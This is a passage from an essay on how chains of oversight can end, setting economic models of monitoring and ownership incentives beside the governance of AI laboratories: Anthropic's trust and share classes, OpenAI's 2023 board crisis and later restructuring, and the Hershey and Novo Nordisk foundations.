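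Rahman's answer to the regress also covers any shortcuts Robinson might take that nobody has foreseen. If a shortcut changes the pattern of reports, the principal can detect it and make it unprofitable. If the shortcut leaves the pattern unchanged whatever Friday does, then Robinson is still catching Friday when he shirks, and nobody needs to prevent the shortcut.

Organisations already run tests like this. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand in all of it. A federal audit unit smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the patrols.

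The contract's main weakness is that Friday can tell Robinson what he was instructed to do, and then both can rest. Rahman found payments that would make Friday unwilling to tell the truth, but none that would stop Robinson from buying the information. A second worker makes it possible to design payments that withstand such deals. Strulovici points out that the principal could also make a corrupt deal with the worker.

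The principal must also keep the instructions secret and pay as promised. With a second worker, Rahman can arrange for Robinson and the two workers to pay one another, so that the principal spends nothing and has no reason to lie about the instructions. He concludes that nobody needs to monitor the principal. That is reasonable if the principal has no other stake in the result, but a laboratory chief does. An outside body could run the tests, for instance by having the chief occasionally file a forbidden request to see whether the person with the veto refuses. But the chief could tell that person which requests were tests, and the real ones would then go through. The outside body could avoid this by secretly sending test requests in the chief's name, if it could make them convincing.

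### Law as a shared expectation

Some economists explain law without a last guardian by treating it as a shared expectation. George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite, for example, model laws and authority using only "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

Suppose that ten officers must each decide whether to obey a court or a chief who defies it, and that each mainly wants to be on the same side as the others. Each officer's best choice is then to obey whichever one they expect the others to obey. A court ruling can settle the matter by leading the officers to expect one another to take the same side, even though it gives the court no new weapons and the officers no more pay. Coup plotters who seize a radio station rely on the same effect.

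Each officer here obeys because of the others, so nobody has to stand above all ten. Kaushik Basu makes a similar point in *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021). A society may have many equilibria, and a convention can help people acting only from self-interest settle on a better one. One of his examples is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people could each gain by cheating today but would lose the other's cooperation later. Myerson's lecture suggests a looser idea than Nash equilibrium, a set of actions that nobody has reason to leave if they expect everyone else to stay within it.

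Expectations can support a bad arrangement just as well, however. In a police force where everyone expects colleagues to take bribes and punish informers, an honest officer has good reason to keep quiet. A convention also can bring about an outcome only if self-interest would sustain it once people expected it. Basu concludes that no magic bullet for a fair society exists, not just that nobody has found one yet.

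### Specialised enforcers and the community

A community can punish wrongdoers itself by refusing to deal with them. Medieval Maghribi traders kept their overseas agents honest this way, and ranchers in Shasta County, California, have long had informal rules of their own. Elinor Ostrom's experiments, described in a later section, tested whether groups can police themselves. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky asked when a society does better to appoint specialists such as police, and what would make them do their job.

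In their simplest model, producers repeatedly choose how much effort to put into something that benefits everyone, including an enforcer. If a producer shirks, the enforcer can punish that producer at some loss to itself. If the enforcer doesn't, all the producers permanently stop contributing. The enforcer punishes shirkers to keep the cooperation going, so nobody has to supervise the enforcer.

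The most the enforcer will spend on a punishment is δ/(1 − δ) × k × f, where k is the number of producers, f is the benefit the enforcer gets from each of them per period, and δ is the weight the enforcer gives the next period relative to the present one. Suppose five producers each provide a benefit of 2 per period. If δ is 0.8, the enforcer will spend up to 40 on a punishment. If δ is 0.4, perhaps because the enforcer expects the arrangement to collapse soon, the limit is about 6.7, so the enforcer will not carry out a punishment that requires spending 10.

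Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that policing often works better without added punishment by the community. If producers also stopped cooperating after every offence, the enforcer would have less future cooperation to protect and would be willing to put less effort into punishment. When each unit of the enforcer's effort does at least one unit of harm to the offender, the best arrangement is a single punishment followed by an immediate return to cooperation. Where punishment is less effective, the community has to help, for example by excluding the offender. Specialist enforcers also make mistakes less dangerous. A mistaken accusation can start a feud in a community that punishes collectively, whereas in this model cooperation collapses only if a producer and the enforcer both make mistakes.

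The model deals mainly with enforcers who fail to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention that real enforcers may also use their weapons to rob the producers, and regard this as a similar problem at their level of abstraction. The two problems are similar as long as the enforcer wants something that the producers can withhold. With δ at 0.8, an enforcer who could steal 30 would not, because the lost cooperation is worth 40. But an enforcer who could take the producers' output by force for ever would lose nothing when they stopped cooperating, and the same is true of a laboratory chief whose AI systems did the producers' work. A successful seizure of power may also leave the community no later chance to respond.

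These arrangements rest on different assumptions about information, repetition and trust.

| Arrangement | What ends the regress | What people must know | Must they meet again? | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected supervisors | Voters | What the officials did | Yes, at the next election | Whoever runs the elections |
| Three guards in a circle | Each guard answers to another | When the guard they watch has cheated | No | Whoever pays for reports |
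| High pay for officials | A leader who keeps promises | Enough to catch some corruption | Yes, over a career | The leader |
| Secret tests | A principal with no stake in the result | Only the principal and the worker know the instruction | No | The principal |
| Shared expectation | Everyone's belief about everyone else | What the rule is, and that others will follow it | Not always | Nobody, if all hear the same message |
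| Enforcer and community | The threat to stop cooperating | Whether the enforcer punished offenders | Yes, indefinitely | Nobody |

All these models also assume that people can roughly predict what a set of rules will lead to. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, point out that the framers of the US Constitution could not. The framers knew that the central government needed taxes to support an army, because the states' voluntary contributions had been too small. Many delegates also feared a strong government after living under British rule. The delegates spent much of their debate on which outcomes the proposed rules would produce, rather than which outcomes were best, and nobody could list everything that future officials might do. The designers of a scheme to control an AI laboratory would face the same difficulty.

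Postlewaite and Schmeidler therefore suggest asking how badly a participant could fare if other people do not behave as the theory predicts. Under some mechanisms that work perfectly in theory, a small departure by one person can be disastrous, and a participant who did everything right can lose everything. Rahman's contract has a milder version of this fault. If Friday is told to work but misunderstands and shirks, Robinson loses his pay even though he reports the truth.

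## Can an owner be the final monitor?

Several schemes in the last section relied on someone at the top having a good reason to run them properly. A business owner seems to have one, because an owner is usually a *residual claimant*, the party that keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. The owner therefore loses money when supervision is poor. If this incentive is strong enough, the chain of oversight can end with the owner.

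Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this argument in a 1972 article on why firms exist. They started from work that people do as a team, such as loading heavy cargo. Anyone can count the crates on the lorry, but it is hard to tell how much each worker lifted, so each is tempted to leave the lifting to the others.

Suppose two workers split their team's output equally. Each adds 10 to the output by working, but the effort is as bad for them as losing 6. If both work, each gets 10, for a net gain of 4. If only one works, each gets 5, and the slacker has made no effort, so their net gain is 5. So both slack, and the team produces nothing.

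Now suppose a monitor watches the workers, which takes effort worth 1, and pays 7 to each one who works. Output is 20 and wages take 14, which leaves the monitor 6, or 5 after subtracting the effort. A monitor who stopped watching would save 1 but lose the 6, because the workers would slack again. Nobody has to watch the monitor, because the monitor bears the loss from their own slacking.

*階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), a Japanese review of the debate that followed, quotes the five rights that Alchian and Demsetz gave such an owner: to keep the residual, observe the work, be the common party to every contract, decide who belongs to the team, and sell all these rights. Any worker may leave, but only the owner can remove someone else.

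### The boat pullers who hired an overseer

The best-known illustration comes from a 1983 article by the economist Steven Cheung, which describes workers who towed boats along Chinese rivers before Communist rule and agreed to hire a monitor to whip them. An extract in the blog post *Incentives matter* (2008) includes Cheung's remark that measuring each worker's effort would be too costly even if all of them were honest.

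The evidence for the story is very weak. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022), another blog post, quotes Cheung's own account from 2018. As a wartime refugee in Guangxi, he travelled on a river where men dragged the boat with ropes and an overseer carried a whip. His mother told him the boatmen had hired the overseer. Cheung was seven at the time, and he conceded she might have invented this to entertain him. He also said he had tried to stop a colleague, John McManus, from publishing the story in 1975.

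Later writers moved the scene to the Yangtze and added a horrified American lady, who became a titled Englishwoman in later versions. In 2015 a leading economics journal printed a version in which a man with a whip stands over oarsmen. It put the story in quotation marks and cited Cheung's article, but the cited page doesn't mention an Englishwoman, the Yangtze or oarsmen.

The story may still be useful as a parable, but the overseer never becomes the residual claimant, which is the step that matters for the regress. As Cheung told it, the pullers employed the overseer, and they would still have had to judge whether he was whipping the right people.

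### Why the team cannot simply share its output

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981, published in a journal in 1982) gives the owner a different role. The owner need not watch anyone. The owner's job is to run a pay scheme that does not hand out exactly what the team produces.

Suppose nobody can see who worked, so the two workers must divide their output by a rule that depends only on the total. For both to work, each must lose at least 6 in pay when output drops from 20 to 10, because slacking saves 6 in effort. Since the rule can't single out the slacker, it has to cut both workers' pay by at least 6, or 12 altogether. But a rule that always shares out the whole output can cut total pay by only 10, the amount output fell. So no division of the output, however unequal, will get both to work.

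The example needs effort to cost more than 5, since at a cost of 4 an equal split would be enough. But the problem always arises when workers can vary their effort smoothly, as in Holmström's general proof, which *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out in full. If one worker eases off slightly from the efficient level of effort, output falls by about as much as that worker saves. To deter everyone in a team of n people, total pay would have to fall by about n times that amount.

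An outsider who does none of the work can solve this with a contract that pays each worker 9 if output reaches 20 and leaves the outsider the other 2. If output falls short, the outsider keeps all of it. A worker whose colleague is working now nets 3 by working and nothing by slacking.

The workers could not enforce this penalty on themselves. After a shortfall, they would rather share the 10 they have than throw it away, and because both know this in advance, the threat deters neither. An outsider would have no reason to give the money back, so the threat is credible. The scheme still depends on what the workers expect of each other, since a worker who thinks the other will slack has no reason to work towards a target they cannot reach alone.

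A team whose members dislike risk may sometimes manage without the outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's scheme does not generally get the best effort from such people. The paper proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. This contract shares out the whole output and can work in more cases than any other contract that does so. But somebody has to pick the member who is spared, and a member who expected to be picked might welcome low output.

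### An outsider who gains when the team fails

Holmström's outsider earns 2 when the team succeeds and 10 when one worker slacks. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that such a person has a motive to make the team fail. The outsider could offer one worker 4 to slack, and the worker would accept because working would have netted only 3. Output is then 10, and the outsider keeps 6 after paying the bribe, three times the 2 earned when the team succeeds. The other worker gets no pay for effort worth 6.

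Sabotage is even more profitable if effort can vary smoothly. If one worker eased off just enough to lower output to 19, the outsider could collect the 19, pay that worker 10 and keep 9. Eswaran and Kotwal offered this risk of sabotage as a reason why firms keep paying for supervision when a contract like Holmström's would save the expense.

Bringing in a second outsider restarts the regress. The two workers and the first outsider are now a group of three who might cheat, and the second outsider, hired to discipline them, could make a side deal with any one of them.

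The economist Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that the workers can see the output too. In the model, a team misses its target only if somebody has cheated, so the workers could treat any shortfall as proof of a bribe and dismiss the outsider. Competition for the outsider's job would also discourage cheating, and paying the outsider a fixed salary would remove the motive.

Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller rejected these remedies in 1992. As 鵜野 recounts, they argued that workers who could dismiss the outsider could also demand the forfeited money back, so the penalty would again deter nobody. In real firms machines break down, so a shortfall proves little, and workers may not even know whether there has been one. When the chemical company Du Pont tied pay in its fibres division to profits in 1988, a union representative asked how the staff could check that the division had reached its target, given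 managers' freedom in drawing up the accounts.

A fixed salary removes the outsider's reason to sabotage the team, but also their reason to supervise it. The threat of dismissal doesn't work in the outsider's last year before retirement, when they have nothing to fear from it and would take the bribe. The workers foresee this and dismiss the outsider a year earlier. That year then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every year before it. The retirement bonus in Myerson's lecture would give the outsider something to lose in the last year, if somebody could be trusted to pay it.

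Miller and Hammond (1994), in *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics*, concluded more broadly that every scheme of this kind leaves a residual profit, and that a right to that profit "creates a stake in inefficiency". The owner can promise not to distort the scheme, but the others have no good reason to believe that promise.

The same temptation would arise if AI laboratories had to post a deposit and forfeit it after a safety failure, because whoever received the money would gain from the failure. Dividing a forfeited $3 billion among 300 million people would give each person $10, too little to tempt anyone to cause an accident. Someone would still have to watch the officials who held the money before it was paid out.

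### Owners with small shares, and organisations without owners

People with small shares also have less reason to monitor. In an example about the Du Pont scheme, an employee saves the division $10,000. Half of that goes into a bonus pool for 20,000 people, so the employee receives 25 cents.

The same calculation applies to shareholders in a large company. Suppose a $100,000 investigation would expose a decision by the chief executive that is losing the company $50 million. A shareholder with one ten-thousandth of the shares would recover $5,000, so each small shareholder leaves the investigation to someone else. A fund with 2 per cent would recover $1 million and might well investigate.

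Small shareholders mostly rely on a board, whose members may own little of the company and so need watching themselves. Small shareholders can also sell to a buyer who takes control and replaces the chief executive. Such a buyer has the strong motive that Alchian and Demsetz wanted the final monitor to have, but a founder with most of the votes can refuse to sell.

A non-profit organisation has no residual claimant. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined non-profits by a rule that they may not distribute their profits to the people who control them. He thought this rule attracts donors and customers who cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who pays for food relief in a distant country, for example, rarely sees whether the food arrives, but may trust an organisation whose managers cannot keep the money saved by sending less.

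The rule reduces the temptation that Eswaran and Kotwal described without removing it. Hammond and Miller noted that a charity entitled to the forfeited output would, like an owner, receive more when the team failed, so it might also bribe a worker. Managers can also benefit in other ways, such as higher salaries or bigger offices. Because nobody may keep the surplus, nobody has an owner's motive to prevent waste. OpenAI has both outside equity holders and a non-profit foundation, so its investors have a financial reason to monitor it that the foundation's directors lack.

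### Owners of dangerous technology

Profit gives owners a reason to prevent some of the dangers at an AI laboratory. They lose money if an employee steals a model or customers discover that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Investors who had no part in such a plot would have good reason to stop it if they knew about it.

But an owner monitors whatever affects profit, and staff will respond to whatever the owner rewards. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded from 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms "can be very dysfunctional". His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. At an AI laboratory, revenue and release dates are easy to measure. A safety team that delays a release worsens both measures, and the financial results will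 not show the accident that the team may have prevented.

Limited liability weakens the owner's motive further. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not have to pay for harm beyond what the company is worth.

Suppose a laboratory is worth $500 billion and its owners can add $10 billion by releasing a model early. There is a 1 per cent chance that the release causes an accident that destroys the company and does $5 trillion of damage in all. For everyone taken together, the early release is a terrible bet, with an expected loss of about $40 billion:

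0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −40.1

The owners lose at most the $500 billion, so they expect to gain almost $5 billion:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

Waiting would be better for everyone together if the chance of an accident were above about 0.2 per cent, but better for the owners only above about 2 per cent. Between those two figures, an owner who monitors carefully and cares only about profit will press the chief to take a risk that leaves the world worse off. Better monitoring by such an owner would make the early release more likely, because the owner would notice a cautious chief and push harder.

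Borrowing widens the gap. If lenders had supplied $200 billion of the company's $500 billion, the shareholders would have only $300 billion to lose and would accept a risk of up to about 3.2 per cent. The lenders would be more cautious, because a successful release earns them nothing extra while an accident could cost them the whole loan. They could write limits on risky releases into the loan agreement. But their losses are capped too, so an accident that does $5 trillion of damage is no worse for them than one that only bankrupts the company.

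A pension fund with shares in every industry has more reason for caution, since an accident on that scale would damage its other investments. But such funds usually hold a small part of any one company, so, like other small shareholders, they have little reason to investigate.

These limits apply to owners who want only money. Alchian and Demsetz's argument explains why an owner will not be lazy, but it has little bearing on an owner who wants power. In their account, the owner can dismiss any member of the team and no member can dismiss the owner, so an owner who also manages the firm is an apex insider. The right to the company's profits does not deter an owner who values control of a state above them, and those profits fund the attempt to gain it.

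In this account, the workers' only defence is to leave, which would do little harm to an owner whose AI systems did most of the work. Outside investors in a founder-controlled company like Meta can sell their shares in protest. That may lower the share price, but the founder stays in charge.

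## What happens when the chain ends at a board or trust that chooses its own successors?

An owner who cares only about profit may push a laboratory chief towards danger, and an owner who wants power may be dangerous too. Some founders therefore put a body with no owner at the top. A *self-perpetuating body* is a board or trust whose members choose their own successors, so it can outlive its founders by centuries. Many American hospitals, museums and private universities have one.

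A founder who fears that investors will one day abandon the mission can give final authority to people who own no shares and don't face election. But if those people turn out to be lazy or corrupt, neither owners nor voters can remove them.

### What replaces an overseer

Trustees and directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally for the organisation's purpose. In an ordinary company, shareholders can enforce these duties in court. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves may be too young, scattered or vaguely defined to sue, so the state's attorney general enforces the duties on the public's behalf. A court can then block a sale, remove trustees or change the charity's terms.

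This supervision is thinly staffed. A 2016 survey by Cindy Lott and colleagues found about 355 full-time posts for overseeing charities across the participating American state offices. Most attorneys general are also elected, so they may care more about the people who live near a charity than about its purpose.

A purpose trust has even less supervision. It holds property for a purpose instead of for particular people, and the purpose need not be charitable. It may be that only the people named in its founding document can enforce it. Reputation can help, since trustees with distinguished careers would hate a public failure, but only if outsiders can see what they do.

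A hypothetical example shows why outside enforcement matters so much for a body that chooses its own successors. Suppose five trustees decide by majority, and each new appointee has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. The chance that at least three of the five are bad is then about 0.9 per cent. If an honest outsider replaced all five every five years, the risk would stay at 0.9 per cent in each term. In a self-perpetuating body, a bad majority would appoint more people like itself and never leave. Over 20 renewals, or a century, the chance that such a majority has taken over rises to about 16 per cent. An attorney general who could remove bad trustees would lower that figure, and the comparison would not hold if the outside appointer were dishonest.

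### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the votes that choose the other three.

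The company has several classes of share, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out from the registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | Founder LLC, an entity of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its own directors, and generally nothing else |
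| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

Classes F, T and E carry no economic rights. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote comes from a single share, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote in that decision. After the listing, each founder owns about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares, according to Financial Express. Four founders who together own about 13 per cent of the Class A shares can therefore decide most shareholder votes.

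Anthropic justified this in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. This is close to Glaucon's view that good guardians need no guard. The arrangement keeps any one founder from ruling alone, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

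Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the company announced that the trustees would elect their successors. Anthropic reported that the trust itself later appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the trust's designers at its outside law firm and Yale, explains the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. If a simple majority decides, short terms would also let three trustees drop two dissenters within a year. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, so the chief executive has a voice, but no vote, in choosing the people who choose most of the board.

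### Can the trust stop a decision?

Reports differ on whether the trust can only choose directors or can also veto what the company does. Theo Francis writes in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that the trust can block important decisions. The company's own documents support a narrower reading. In 2023 Anthropic described a right to advance notice of certain actions, not a right to forbid them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the certificate of incorporation in force on 7 October, also describes a right to notice, for example before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to NDTV Profit's account of the registration statement, the trust acts through the board and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

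The October certificate gave the trust one real veto, over the conversion of its share into ordinary stock. On business decisions the trust's influence is indirect. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to learn of it and then persuade their directors to oppose it. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them, elect others and wait for a new vote. The new directors could also dismiss the chief executive. Because this process is slow, the trust is better placed to change the company's direction over time than to block a decision quickly.

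The trustees may not learn of a danger in time. They can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customer confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised might help if they report to the trustees. It is also unclear whether a release would go to the board for a decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring this.

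The trust's majority of seats gives it a majority of votes only if those seats are filled. Its appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, as Anthropic noted at the time. Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three trust appointees, two founders and an investors' director. Under the certificate, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He probably could not have used that power to save his own job, but if the board had split evenly over a release, the trust's side would have lost.

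The trust's control of a fourth seat is in more serious doubt. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes three directors whom the trust elects alone and a seventh whom it can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This is weak evidence against several reports that give the trust four seats outright, because HeadTopics edits with the help of AI and was rewriting a Canadian broadcaster's report. But the claim is harder to ignore because co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a copy of a Reuters report on the filing. If HeadTopics is right, the trust has only three sure votes out of seven and cannot outvote the founders without a director they have accepted.

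The rule that trustees have no financial interest does not extend to the directors they appoint. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and a director the trust appointed, holds some Anthropic stock. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. He could not take that money back for himself, but he might still prefer the shares to rise.

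### Who can change the trust, and who can enforce it?

The trust has never strictly been the top of the chain, because other people can change its terms. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to do so. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and arranged for the required supermajority to grow over time. An older certificate set one threshold at 85 per cent of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI that used an AI model to check the figure.

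The certificate of October 2026 contained no such override, and loops concluded that any remaining one must be in the trust's own agreement. After the company published its prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted it to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would also explain the Class E shares, which let employees vote on limited matters but carry no claim on profits. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

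If that reading is right, the line of authority forms a loop. The trustees choose most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive is one of the founders, who can overrule the trustees if the staff agree. This differs slightly from Hurwicz's circle of guards because the founders also need the staff's consent, so a chief executive could use the override while popular with the staff but not after losing their confidence.

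The people who can enforce the trust's terms are an odd choice to oversee the trustees. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts lets the trust agreement name its enforcers, which according to Morley and colleagues are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Trustees who broke the rules to harm the company would soon face a lawsuit, but if they did nothing while the company took reckless risks, they would harm the public, which cannot sue. Because the statute covers trusts for non-charitable purposes, the attorney general does not have the role here that they have for a charity.

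Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. In Delaware, only investors with a large enough holding can sue directors who fail to do this. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so listing made such a suit much easier to bring.

On 7 October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust seems to be a party to the voting agreement, which may contain promises about whom the trust appoints. The Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. An outsider could therefore tell that the override existed but could not check the exact majority it requires.

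### The chief that OpenAI's board could not dismiss

The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to use its powers against the chief executive, which Anthropic's trust has never publicly done. In 2023 a non-profit board that elected its own members controlled OpenAI. Investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the mission of safe and beneficial AI rather than to anyone's profit.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On Saturday investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. On Sunday Altman came to the office for talks, which failed, and that night the board hired Emmett Shear,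 a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief.

On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before, also signed. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

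The board had the legal power it needed, but it did not have the staff's support. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that employees held valuable equity, so the dismissal threatened their savings as well as their projects. The directors also gave them little reason to accept it. Once most colleagues seemed to be leaving for Microsoft, staying became the risky choice, much as resisting a coup becomes risky when the coup seems to be succeeding. Staff can check a leader by withholding their labour, but in this case their power to do so protected the leader the board had dismissed.

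The board's reason for dismissing Altman is still disputed, which affects what can be learned from the case. An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) treats the directors as guardians who harmed both investors and their own cause, since Altman stayed and the directors who cared about safety left. An independent review, Stokel-Walker notes, found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety. On either account, the next board's members know that Altman stayed and those directors left.

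Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that weekend that the same thing could not happen at his company. That is plausible if he meant that the board would not surprise investors, who were represented on it. But the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board could be stronger at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff had no vote and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic staff who supported a dismissed chief executive could, if Mowshowitz is right, join the founders and lawfully overrule the trust.

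### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to stop the change, but they agreed not to object in return for conditions.

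In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they deal with safety and security. OpenAI must notify her office before any significant change to its governance.

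The committee's veto can only block a release, so adding it should not make abuse more likely. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group advises on risk, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. But an approved release then goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and intervenes. The veto also does little about a model that the chief executive uses inside the company and never releases, which is the case that worried Forethought. The committee might still reach such a model through its authority over safety procedures.

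The foundation's power to remove directors looks stronger than any power Anthropic's trust has, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves. Altman sat on both boards when the structure took effect. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was better than earlier plans, which would have left the non-profit with grants to distribute and little control.

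Delaware's conditions address part of this problem. They required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, already met that condition. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, shortly before the deadline, and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Few people seem both to understand the technology well enough to oversee it and to be acceptable to founders.

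OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a public official who can enforce its purpose. The strength of this check depends on the official, as a much older case from Pennsylvania shows.

### Hershey and the attorney general

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphan boys in 1909, and he later gave its trust most of his fortune. The trust's board elects its own members. In 2002 the trust held about three-quarters of the votes in the Hershey company, and most of the school's wealth depended on that one stock. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office had encouraged the board to diversify. In July the public learned that the trustees planned to sell the company.

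People in the town of Hershey protested because they feared for their jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. On 4 September the court temporarily barred the trustees from going ahead. About two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. Most of those who had favoured a sale soon left the board, and Pennsylvania passed a law requiring such trusts to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company.

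The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. In a 2008 article, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff adjusted for movements in the wider market and estimated that Fisher's intervention had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million belonging to the trust. On this account, the official who was meant to protect poor children served local voters at the children's expense.

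The calculation measures only what shareholders lost, not what the town kept, and it treats the price of a possible takeover as the company's value. Keeping the company did not ruin the school. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered more than twice Wrigley's price per share, adjusted for a stock split, and the Hershey company turned that down too.

Later attorneys general dealt with a more familiar failure. The trust had bought a struggling golf course for much more than its appraised value, and its board members were earning large fees for part-time work. Agreements in 2013 and 2016 tightened the rules on conflicts of interest, limited pay, led long-serving members to leave and capped service at ten years. The state did change who sat on a self-perpetuating board, but only after years of newspaper reports and complaints from former pupils. The harm in that case was overspending. An attorney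 general who took ten years to correct a laboratory's trustees might be too late.

### Novo Nordisk and a foundation with votes

A foundation controls about 77 per cent of the votes at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28 per cent of its shares. The foundation's board chooses most of its own members, and employees elect the rest. Danish law lets foundations own businesses permanently, and a public agency supervises these foundations.

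Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half after the middle of 2024 as Eli Lilly took sales from it. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive, began attending its board meetings. In October the foundation and the board failed to agree on how many directors to replace, and the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would leave. In November shareholders elected Sørensen chairman, with the foundation's votes deciding the result.

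The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's directors had failed. It controlled most of the shareholder votes, its board included someone who knew how to run the company, and no popular leader was threatening to take the staff to a competitor. Because the dispute was about commercial performance, other shareholders also had no reason to fear that the foundation would sacrifice their returns to its mission.

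But the foundation had used its power to command, and its chairman ended up leading both the foundation and the company board it oversaw. Other shareholders, who own almost three-quarters of the company, could not have prevented this. Anyone who thinks Sørensen's judgement is poor now has to rely on the foundation's other members or on the Danish agency. The change also brought no quick commercial gain. In February 2026 the company forecast that its sales would fall that year, though prices and competition would have hurt sales under any board.

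### The dispute over trusts at AI laboratories

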